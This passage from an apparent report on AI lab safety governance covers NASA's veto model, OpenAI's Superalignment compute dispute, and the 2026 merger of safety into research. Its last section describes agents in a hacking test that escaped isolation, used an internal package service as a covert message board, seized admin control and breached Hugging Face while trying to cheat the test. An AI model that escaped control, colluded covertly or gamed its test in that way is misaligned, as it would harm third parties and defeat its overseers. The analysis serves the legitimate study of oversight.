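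A veto may also make project managers feel less responsible for safety, because they can push for speed and assume that whoever approves the design will catch any mistake. In a history published by NASA (2006), Alexander Brown reads the official reports on three of the agency's fatal accidents as evidence that management and engineering had been growing apart. A formal division between them could make this worse. NASA tries to prevent this by having the programme manager sign for the remaining risk, so that approval does not transfer responsibility. This is a good rule, but the confusion over Starliner suggests that a signature before launch does not settle who is in charge when something goes wrong afterwards.

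Another danger is capture, in which the people who check a project gradually come to see things as its staff do. They work with the staff every day, rely on the project's data and may want a job there later. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board worried about inspectors who became too "familiar" with the programmes they oversaw. Separate funding and long terms of office reduce the danger. Keeping inspectors at a distance does not, or at least not without a drawback, because NASA kept its distance from Starliner and ended up knowing too little about it.

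The board warned in its report that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complex, and that complexity can itself cause accidents. Someone who believes others are checking may also check less carefully. These concerns count against adding more approvers, but not against moving an existing power from the project to someone independent, which was most of what the board proposed.

On balance, the case for a technical veto is good where the danger is severe, the failure would be hard to reverse and the project has a strong incentive to go ahead. The evidence comes mostly from accident investigations, which are detailed but cover only disasters, and nobody can count how many failed launches engineers have prevented by refusing approval.

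### What AI labs lack

A NASA engineer who refuses a thruster waiver can point to the difference between the temperature in the tests and the temperature in flight. NASA also has a written standard, NASA-STD 8709.20, for requesting relief from its safety requirements. A technical authority in an AI lab would have far less to enforce, because engineers have no agreed limit on how often a model may deceive its users and no agreed test that shows its goals are the intended ones. A model may also behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested.

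Without standards, a refusal becomes one expert's opinion against another's. The head of the launch can appeal to a chief executive who may be unable to judge the science, and the person who wants to wait is likely to end up bearing the burden of proof, as happened at Thiokol. Labs also write most of the existing rules themselves, even where the law requires them to publish those rules, and a company under pressure can rewrite a rule more easily than it can publicly grant itself a waiver.

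NASA asks for the consent of its astronauts, who know they bear the risk and can refuse to fly. AI labs have no equivalent, because most of the people a dangerous model might harm are outside the company and will never be asked to accept the risk.

A lab could still give a technical authority some requirements that anyone can check. It could require testers to finish a named set of tests on the exact version the company plans to release, and bar the head of the launch from setting the pay of whoever is in charge of testing. It could also require the head of the launch to show that the model is safe enough, rather than requiring doubtful colleagues to prove it is dangerous. With these rules, the hypothetical lab would have caught its incomplete launch tests, though the rules would not show whether the tests measured the right thing.

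To find that out, the lab needs the kind of study that the alignment team in the same example wanted to run. Good results could eventually give a technical authority a standard to enforce. If every launch takes the researchers away from that work, the authority will keep checking whether the tests are complete without knowing how much evidence a pass provides.

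## OpenAI's Superalignment team: two scientific leads without control of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team for the kind of long-term alignment research that product launches tend to crowd out. It put two well-known scientists in charge and publicly promised the team a large amount of compute. Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

The team studied how to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year target for solving the main technical problems. Labs trained their chatbots partly by asking people which of several answers they preferred, and OpenAI expected this to stop working once models did things too complicated for people to judge.

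The researchers planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run many copies of it. Before relying on it, they would need to know whether it was following its developers' intentions or only appeared to be. They planned to use AI to help people check other AI systems' work and to search inside models for problems. They would also deliberately train some models to behave badly, to test whether their methods detected them.

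Much of the Superalignment team's work needed compute. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, one of the team's two leaders, described its strategy as turning compute into alignment.

### Two scientists in charge

Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of the nonprofit board that controlled the company. Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment. His farewell post, quoted in Mathew's *OpenAI leader resigns, accuses company of putting ‘shiny products’ above safety*, also listed him as an executive.

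The announcement did not divide duties between the two leads, and neither was mainly a manager. The team did advertise for research managers to run groups of researchers. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a manager and a research lead could share a team if they got along very well and the manager understood the work in detail. But he preferred one person who could do both jobs, though he admitted that the two sets of skills might be "anticorrelated".

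OpenAI's previous alignment team had worked on both current and future models. After ChatGPT's success, the work on current models spread to other teams and, by Leike's estimate, grew to involve more than a hundred people. Superalignment, with about 20 people, took over the research on future models. Its researchers avoided most of ChatGPT's deadlines, but their work was the part of alignment research least useful to the company's products.

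### What 20 percent could mean

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike told Filan that "secured" meant all the compute the company could already use or had ordered. The figure had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but a much larger one might have left too little for training new models. If the team needed more, he said, it would have to ask for it.

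OpenAI published no schedule for providing the promised compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the company never told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a lab has secured 100 units of compute, each equal to a year's work by 1 percent of its machines, and promises 20 of them to alignment over four years. Its annual compute doubles each year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth. The table gives the units for alignment under each reading, with their share of that year's compute in brackets.

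| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including new machines | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 of 1,500 (20%) |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 of 1,500 (5.3%) |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 of 1,500 (1.3%) |
| 20 units in total, mostly at the end | 2 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 2 (0.5%) | 14 (1.75%) | 20 of 1,500 (1.3%) |

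The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise gives alignment 15 times as much compute as the two strictest readings. It contradicts OpenAI's wording, which covered only the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Many people nevertheless understood the promise that way. For example, Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources.

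The other three readings all fit the wording. A company could set aside a fifth of its current machines for four years, giving the team 20 units every year, or treat the 20 units as a fixed budget that the researchers gradually use up. Under any of these readings, the team's share of the lab's compute shrinks for at least the first three years, even if the company delivers everything it promised.

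It was also unclear who could spend the compute. OpenAI promised it for superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet", and expected many other teams to contribute. Leike confirmed to Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". For instance, if Superalignment developed a promising method, another team with more experience of large training runs might scale it up and use most of the compute.

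OpenAI later described the promise more broadly. In July 2024, after the team had gone, five US senators asked OpenAI in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024) whether it would honour its commitment. According to NDTV, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Leike's remarks from 2023 support Altman in that the compute was never reserved for a single team. But they don't support counting all safety work towards the 20 percent, because OpenAI had announced Superalignment as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT.

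### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had to rely on the company's ordinary compute budget, which executives reassessed every quarter.

Researchers who needed more compute between the quarterly meetings could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leadership routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, also took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

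The team still produced research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that the company had never used it. The agreements gave former employees a strong reason to stay silent, so those who did talk to Kahn may have been unusually angry. However, William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, later gave a similar account under his own name. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told a Senate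 subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

The reports do not show whether OpenAI broke its promise. Under an even split of a fixed budget, the invented lab would owe its team only about four units after ten months, also far short of 20. OpenAI has not published what the team received, so outsiders cannot check whether it met the stricter readings of the promise. If it planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it had not yet broken its promise when the team ended. But such a plan should have had a date and someone responsible for it, and Kahn's sources knew of neither.

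### The resignations and the company's reply

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it, then publicly expressed regret when the staff rebelled. Altman returned as chief executive and Sutskever left the board. According to some reports, Sutskever still led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he never came back to work and had no part in directing the team after Thanksgiving.

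Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, saying he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike followed within days. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he first posted only "I resigned" on 15 May and gave his reasons two days later.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Compute was therefore only part of the dispute, and more of it might not have kept him at OpenAI.

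Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They called for rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less work on theoretical ways to make future models safe. In Kahn's account of the reply, they did not address how much compute the team had received.

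OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other parts of the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over responsibility for the alignment work, but by August he too had left, as had Collin Burns, who had led the team's research on how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones (Fortune, 2024). The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts Superalignment as the first of three safety structures that OpenAI had taken apart by 2026, though the company disputes the most recent case.

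### The five powers at Superalignment

| Power | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Sutskever and Leike, within the limits of their compute |
| Allocating people and compute | The co-leads recruited researchers and directed their work; senior executives controlled compute |
| Setting pay and promotion | Not public, though Leike probably had some influence as head of alignment |
| Stopping work or a release | The co-leads could drop a line of research; they had no published power to hold back a model |
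| Answering for the outcome | The co-leads for the research; nobody by name for delivering the compute |

Leike openly accepted responsibility for the team's four-year goal. When Filan asked what would happen if the team missed it, he replied that they would have to tell the public. McGrew and Murati, who took part in the decisions about compute, had made no such promise. LIGO's first project manager had been in a similar position to Leike's.

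Leike also described how a lab might come to release an unsafe model. In his example, a company expects to earn a billion dollars a week from a new system, but a few experts remain worried. The company waits a week, then another, and the experts' tests are still inconclusive. Leike hoped to avoid this by getting much better at measuring alignment. But that research needed compute, and the executives who controlled the compute would also have been under pressure to release the model.

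Sutskever's seat on the board let him help remove the chief executive if enough other members agreed, but he could not use a board vote to settle an ordinary request for compute.

### Why the compute did not arrive

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after the November 2023 board crisis. One disputed this, saying the problems had been there from the start. Both could be right if an existing shortage became more severe. The crisis might then explain the later refusals, but not why the team had no settled allocation in its first four months. No direct evidence shows that executives refused the team's requests in order to punish Sutskever.

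Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its compute. This agrees with Katz and Allen's finding that engineering teams did better when one of their managers clearly had influence in the wider organisation. It also shows a weakness of having famous co-leads, because in Sutskever's absence Leike kept the title and the research agenda but could not take over his influence. But if the one dissenting source is right, even Sutskever, who was chief scientist and had a seat on the board, had not been able to secure the compute.

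OpenAI was training new models and running a very popular product on the same kind of chips the team wanted, so a shortage may have led it to turn down just as many requests from other research teams. Kahn gives no refusal rates for those teams, so it isn't possible to tell whether executives singled out Superalignment. But a team only needs a guaranteed share when chips are scarce, so a shortage would be a poor excuse for missing the target.

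OpenAI's leaders may have doubted that the experiments were worth the compute. Leike had told Filan that the team had a lot of work to do before it could use it well, and that GPT-4, then the company's best model, was not very useful for alignment research. An executive could reasonably have concluded that the plan was two years too early. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the possible benefits of moving the researchers into the broader research organisation, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

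Some commentators suspected a larger change of mind. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* asked whether the company now thought it had overestimated the danger, but pointed out that Schulman expected human-level AI within two or three years. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, law professor Salib (2024) considered whether the company had closed an obsolete team, but rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable. That argument is stronger for Leike, since Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive and may have had little future at OpenAI whatever happened to the research.

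The best-supported explanation for the refusals is that OpenAI's promise of compute was undefined and the team lost Sutskever, the person most able to press for it. The team had to secure its compute again every quarter, for the last six months without him. A compute shortage or doubts about the research could have been the reason for any particular refusal.

### Would a manager or a written rule have helped?

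OpenAI never gave the Superalignment team a strong managerial partner, so the effect of having one can only be inferred. Such a manager might have asked in July 2023 how the company would count the 20 percent of compute it had promised the team, and kept a record of each refusal. The manager could also have prepared the quarterly compute requests, leaving Leike more time for research. But the manager would still have been asking the same executives, probably with less influence than Sutskever had, and might have depended on them for promotion. The team would have gained most from a manager those executives already trusted.

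A written allocation rule would probably have made more difference. For the invented lab, it might have guaranteed the team five units a year and let it carry over anything unused, so that the team would not lose compute by starting slowly. The rule would also have needed to list what work qualified and allow only the chief executive to suspend the rule, giving the board written reasons. The team could then have used its own allowance in most of the cases where it had to ask for flex compute.

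If Leike's doubts about GPT-4 were right, the guarantee might have left some of the machines idle in the first year while other researchers waited to use them. The team might also have kept a weak project going, as the well-funded young drug companies did. An outside review after two years, with the power to release unused compute to other teams, would have reduced both problems.

Even a good written rule on compute might not have saved the team. One of its leaders had tried to remove Altman, who returned as chief executive, and OpenAI could have rewritten the rule. Leike also objected to the company's priorities, which no allocation of compute to a single team would have changed. But when he resigned, he could have used a written rule to show exactly how much compute the team was supposed to get, and OpenAI would have had to explain any shortfall.

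## OpenAI's paired research heads and the 2026 merger of safety with research

When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Altman made Jakub Pachocki chief scientist. Mark Chen became chief research officer in March 2025. The two share leadership of OpenAI's entire research organisation, which has included the safety teams since July 2026.

### How Pachocki and Chen divide the work

Pachocki has led research projects at OpenAI since 2017. OpenAI (2024) credited him with running the development of GPT-4 and with refocusing the company on scaling up deep learning. As he and Chen described their jobs to MIT Technology Review in July 2025, Pachocki sets the research roadmap and the long-term technical vision, while Chen shapes and manages the research teams. The boundary is loose, since both are researchers and get involved in technical problems.

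Pachocki therefore mainly sets scientific direction and Chen mainly manages execution, but Chen has far more say over the science than the people manager of Anthropic's interpretability team had. According to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen helps decide which ideas get compute in a lab of about 500 people, and has had to rank about 300 internal projects. Ranking a study of deceptive models against other projects requires judging how much the lab is likely to learn from it.

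In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman wrote that Chen would keep pushing the frontier "in capability and safety" and would also "tightly integrate research and product development", so that research became products faster. In most of the cases so far, product pressure came from someone outside the research team, such as the head of a launch. At OpenAI, it comes partly from the duties of the person who manages the researchers.

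The pair have said they want to shield some research from this pressure. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a joint interview, discusses how to prioritise compute and protect fundamental research inside a product company. The pair's main long-term goal was an automated researcher, an AI system that could come up with valuable new ideas by itself. Some of their staff soon described OpenAI's treatment of long-term work less favourably.

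### Staff complaints and Chen's reply

In early 2026 ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times carries the full article, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people said researchers who did not work on language models were often refused, or got too few credits to tell whether an idea worked. Getting too few credits can be worse than getting none, because the researcher spends months on an experiment and has only an inconclusive result to show when applying again.

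The pressure grew in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. One former senior employee said that OpenAI was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but that people who did it felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

Chen rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and included hundreds of bottom-up projects. He also argued that deploying research improved the science by speeding up feedback.

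Both accounts could be accurate. If most of the foundational research is about language models, it could take most of the compute while a researcher with a different idea gets almost none. Chen gave no breakdown that would settle this. The ten employees were not a random sample, and some had already left.

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing designs were more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years at the company.

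Pachocki, the scientific head, reportedly stood in Tworek's way for scientific reasons. A chief scientist with power over compute can close off a line of work as easily as protect it, although much of the case for giving scientists that power assumes they will protect unfashionable research. A scientific judgement is also harder to appeal against than a manager's deadline. LIGO had this problem when Vogt kept the gas laser. An alignment team could face the same obstacle as Tworek if Pachocki doubted its method. But he may simply have been right about continual learning, and somebody has to turn down most of the 300 projects.

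Little of the Financial Times' evidence concerns safety directly. The closest case is that of Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy and moved to Anthropic. Two people said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

The squeeze also affected products. The teams behind OpenAI's video and image generators felt neglected, and in March 2026 Altman told staff that the company would close its Sora video app, which employees had complained was a drag on compute, as The Information reported. OpenAI seems to have favoured whatever improved its main language models, whether research or product work. That preference could help alignment researchers who make the next model better behaved, but not a team that wants six weeks of compute for a study with no use in any current product.

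### The end of the Mission Alignment team

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026).

Accounts of the team's purpose differ. Platformer says it was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Ropek quotes the company's broader description of a team working to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment.

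That last description is generous, since the seven-person team was much smaller than Superalignment. Closing it probably reduced OpenAI's alignment research only slightly. The greater loss may have been a group with time to ask whether the company's decisions still fitted its mission. Someone on a product or training team would find that question awkward to raise.

In August 2025 Chen moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shaped how ChatGPT treats its users, into the larger Post Training group, which improves models after their initial training. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* reports that the team then answered to that group's leader. In July 2026 he made a similar change to safety as a whole, merging it with research.

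### Reporting lines before and after July 2026

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems was Johannes Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and taken over the job in 2024. His work included alignment methods and tests for dangerous capabilities. Mia Glaese was head of alignment and a vice-president of research. Altman oversaw the safety and security teams directly until March, when he gave this up to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centres.

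The merger became public on 10 July, when *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) described a memo from Chen to staff. The safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the critical newsletter aidatumpoint, Glaese reports to Chen.

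| Area | Early 2026 | After the July changes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight of safety | Altman directly, until March | Chen, through Glaese |
| Safety systems | Heidecke | Jain, reporting to Glaese |
| Alignment | Glaese | Glaese |
| Catastrophic risks | Preparedness team, led by Dylan Scandinaro from February | Separate leaders for each risk area, reporting to Jain |
| OpenAI's mission | Achiam's team, until February | No separate team |

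Chen attributed the change to much faster model training and much shorter release cycles, which he said had left OpenAI with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Zeff that safety work needed to be part of developing the most advanced models, with an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

Heidecke's departure followed the reorganisation, but neither he nor OpenAI has publicly connected the two. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists others with safety roles who left at about the same time: Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. One of Axios' sources saw that summer's wider wave of executive departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Glaese and Jain took over with fewer experienced colleagues to back them in an argument.

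It is also unclear how much research Glaese controls. Some reports describe her as the single head of research and safety, but Zeff reports that the safety teams moved to her and mentions no capability team that did. If she does not run the teams that train the most powerful models, she cannot take compute from them for an alignment study and has to ask Chen, just as the head of a separate safety department would have had to ask someone. Chen would then be the lowest-ranking executive who can weigh all of OpenAI's safety work against all of its capability research, and Chen is also responsible for speeding research into products.

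### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in 2023 to evaluate whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded it at the end of July. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

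The Financial Times and OpenAI agree on most of the facts. The Financial Times reported that responsibility for biological risk, cybersecurity and other areas had gone to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, whom it now called head of safety. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

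Whether several specialists with the same boss are still a team remains in dispute, but who combines their findings matters more for safety. A model might fall just short of the worrying level in both biology and cybersecurity, and each specialist could reasonably approve it. Someone has to ask what a person could do with both abilities at once. The Next Web's original article argued that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain receives all the assessments, but she also has to run the rest of safety systems.

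The old team was not a very stable safeguard either. Its founder, Aleksander Mądry, led it for less than a year before the company moved him to another research role, as Palazzolo reported in 2024 in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 and became an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. Scandinaro had the job for about five months. A new leader has had little time to build the kind of influence that Katz and Allen's project managers needed.

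By April 2025, OpenAI had consolidated all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, according to a spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Agarwal chaired the committee at the time. If the committee kept its authority, splitting up the specialists would change who prepares the evidence but leave the formal review in place. However, Agarwal left in July 2026, the same month as the changes to Preparedness.

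OpenAI continued to use the Preparedness Framework, its rules for classifying dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. In early August it slowed work on its next model, Astra, over concern about the model's hacking abilities. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model this rating. The specialists could therefore still produce an unwelcome finding after the reorganisation. OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the work, so it is unclear whether the finding came up through Jain or executives acted on their own.

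### What safety gains from being inside research

The best argument for the merger is that a model acquires many of its behaviors during training, when they are easiest to correct. A separate safety department that receives a finished model can add filters or ask for a delay, but it can't easily change what the model has learned.

Shorter release cycles make it more disruptive to leave safety testing until the end. Suppose a lab takes 24 weeks to train and release a model, and safety researchers test it in the last four. They find that training has taught the model to hide its mistakes, and retraining takes six weeks, which delays the release by a quarter of the cycle. If the lab shortens its cycle to eight weeks, the same tests take up half of it, and the same retraining delays the release by three quarters of a cycle. Executives will be much more tempted to release the model with a quick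 patch. Researchers who work with the training team might notice the behavior in the second week and change the training before the behavior becomes established.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case of this kind. During limited use inside the company, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before allowing limited use again. Such work requires close cooperation between safety researchers, engineers and the people who train models. But OpenAI published this account ten days after news of the merger, so most of the work probably took place under the old structure, and the case supports close cooperation more than a single chain of command.

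Supporters can also point to the people in charge. The merger gave Glaese, an alignment researcher, a more senior role. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and recalls that early results with reasoning models in 2023 left him and a colleague wondering how to alert people to what was coming. A chief scientist with these views may prioritize alignment without a safety department having to demand it.

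A central safety team also has weaknesses. The Next Web points out that it can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, because those writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. NASA's hands-off approach to Starliner had a similar drawback.

### What safety loses

Critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. The reporting lines support their argument. If Jain thinks a model is unsafe and the training team disagrees, she takes the dispute to Glaese, and then to Chen. Until March, Altman directly oversaw the safety teams as chief executive. He had plenty of commercial reasons to want a launch, but a safety leader with access to him could at least raise the objection with the person who had the final say. Now two research executives can settle the dispute, perhaps without Altman hearing about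 it.

Holmes noted that OpenAI's 2024 move of the Superalignment researchers into its research arm seemed to give more power directly to Altman. The 2026 merger increases Chen's power.

A second objection to Chen's explanation is that, by giving the faster pace as the reason for the merger, he treated that pace as settled and reorganised safety work to keep up with it. A safety head outside research would have been freer to argue that OpenAI should release models less often. Glaese can still argue this, but she would be asking her own boss to give up speed he is responsible for delivering. Thiokol's head of engineering had a comparable conflict before the Challenger launch.

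Long-term research may suffer even if every launch decision is sound. Safety researchers who join model development earlier will have more work on each model, and faster cycles will produce more models. Their managers can fill all their time with useful work that is due soon. Studies with no deadline can then slip indefinitely, as in the hypothetical case of the alignment team whose testers were needed for a launch.

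The five powers look like this after the merger. OpenAI has published little about several of them.

| Power | Who appears to hold it |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Pachocki for the overall roadmap; Glaese and her team leaders for safety research |
| Allocating people and compute | Top executives for compute, with Chen helping to rank projects; Glaese for safety staff |
| Setting pay and promotion | Not public, but probably the managers under Chen |
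| Stopping work or a release | Pachocki and Chen can starve a project of compute; the person who can hold back a release is not public |
| Answering for the outcome | Jain for risk assessments, Glaese for safety overall, Chen for both safety and capability |

The last row is clearer than it was for Superalignment, because Chen is now the obvious person to ask if safety research at OpenAI is short of resources. The row above it is the weak point. After the security incident that came to light later in July, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved staff to safety work, so the merged organisation can put safety first once something has visibly gone wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also promised clearer rules on who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the July reorganisation had not settled either question.

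On the evidence so far, the merger is easier to defend for everyday work on current models than for decisions about delaying a model. OpenAI could keep safety researchers beside the training teams while letting Jain take objections directly to the board and having someone outside research set her pay. It could also reserve compute for studies not tied to any release. Neither change would move safety back to the end of the process, which Chen wanted to avoid.

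OpenAI has instead looked outside the company for some of the missing independence. In November 2026 it announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or evaluate AI models, would place assessors inside the company to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors do not depend on Chen for promotion, so they may find it easier than Jain's staff to say that a test was inadequate. But they work there at OpenAI's invitation, and because their task is to evaluate its models and safeguards, they have no say over how much compute its alignment researchers receive.

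## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and the dismissal of OpenAI safety researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, were looking for a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs about six weeks earlier.

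On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, and METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Almost all public information about which employees knew what comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the company's blog post of the same day.

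### Who knew, and who could stop the tests

In May OpenAI was training several research models whose agents were supposed to work separately, many of them without internet access. By 26 May some had got online and were leaving one another messages in Artifactory, an internal service from which they installed software. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory this way, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

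OpenAI has not said which team this was, who its manager was, or whether the team told anyone or could have paused the training. The lesson depends on those details. OpenAI needed a reporting rule if the team told nobody, but such a rule would have made no difference if the team told a manager who thought the behaviour was harmless.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The word "advised" suggests that someone else had the authority to decide, but OpenAI's technical report does not identify that person.

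The advice may have been reasonable given what the staff had found. A test of hacking skill is bound to set off security alarms, and the staff do not seem to have known that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before.

Responders discovered this on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and blocked the vulnerability they had found. They also told JFrog, which makes the software. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Redwood Research writes that "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments", without naming who gave it.

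According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at this point, or understand why communication between agents mattered. In its blog post, OpenAI connects this to the signs that the unnamed team had seen in May. But incident responders had identified the message board on 27 June, only eight days earlier, and neither of OpenAI's accounts explains why this information had not reached the leaders in charge of the response.

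The leaders therefore seem to have treated the problem as a software flaw that their staff had fixed. Rebuilding the service also deleted the agents' messages, but OpenAI had kept a copy of the old storage, so responders could probably have read them if they had known to look. The first test runs that the outside investigators examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again about three hours later.

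Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised another alert, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the active tests. By 20 July they had evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in, and they told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and four days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

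| Date | Who knew | Who could stop the work | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An unnamed internal team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access | Not public | Not public |
| 27 June | Responders had found the message board and linked it to the hacking test | On-call staff gave advice; the person who decided is not public | Not public |
| 5–7 July | Responders knew that agents had taken administrator control; the leaders of the response did not know about the message board | Responders took the service offline; the person who approved the restart is not public | JFrog; whether research or safety leaders heard is not public |
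| 19–21 July | Responders, then teams across the company | Responders stopped the tests; the person who ordered it is not public | Executives, Hugging Face and then the public |

OpenAI could have given job titles and reporting lines in its incident report without naming anyone. A company can have good reasons to leave out names, since employees admit mistakes more readily when they don't expect public blame. But without titles or reporting lines, outsiders can't tell whether the person who approved the restart was responsible for security, safety or finishing the tests.

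### What the outside investigators could examine

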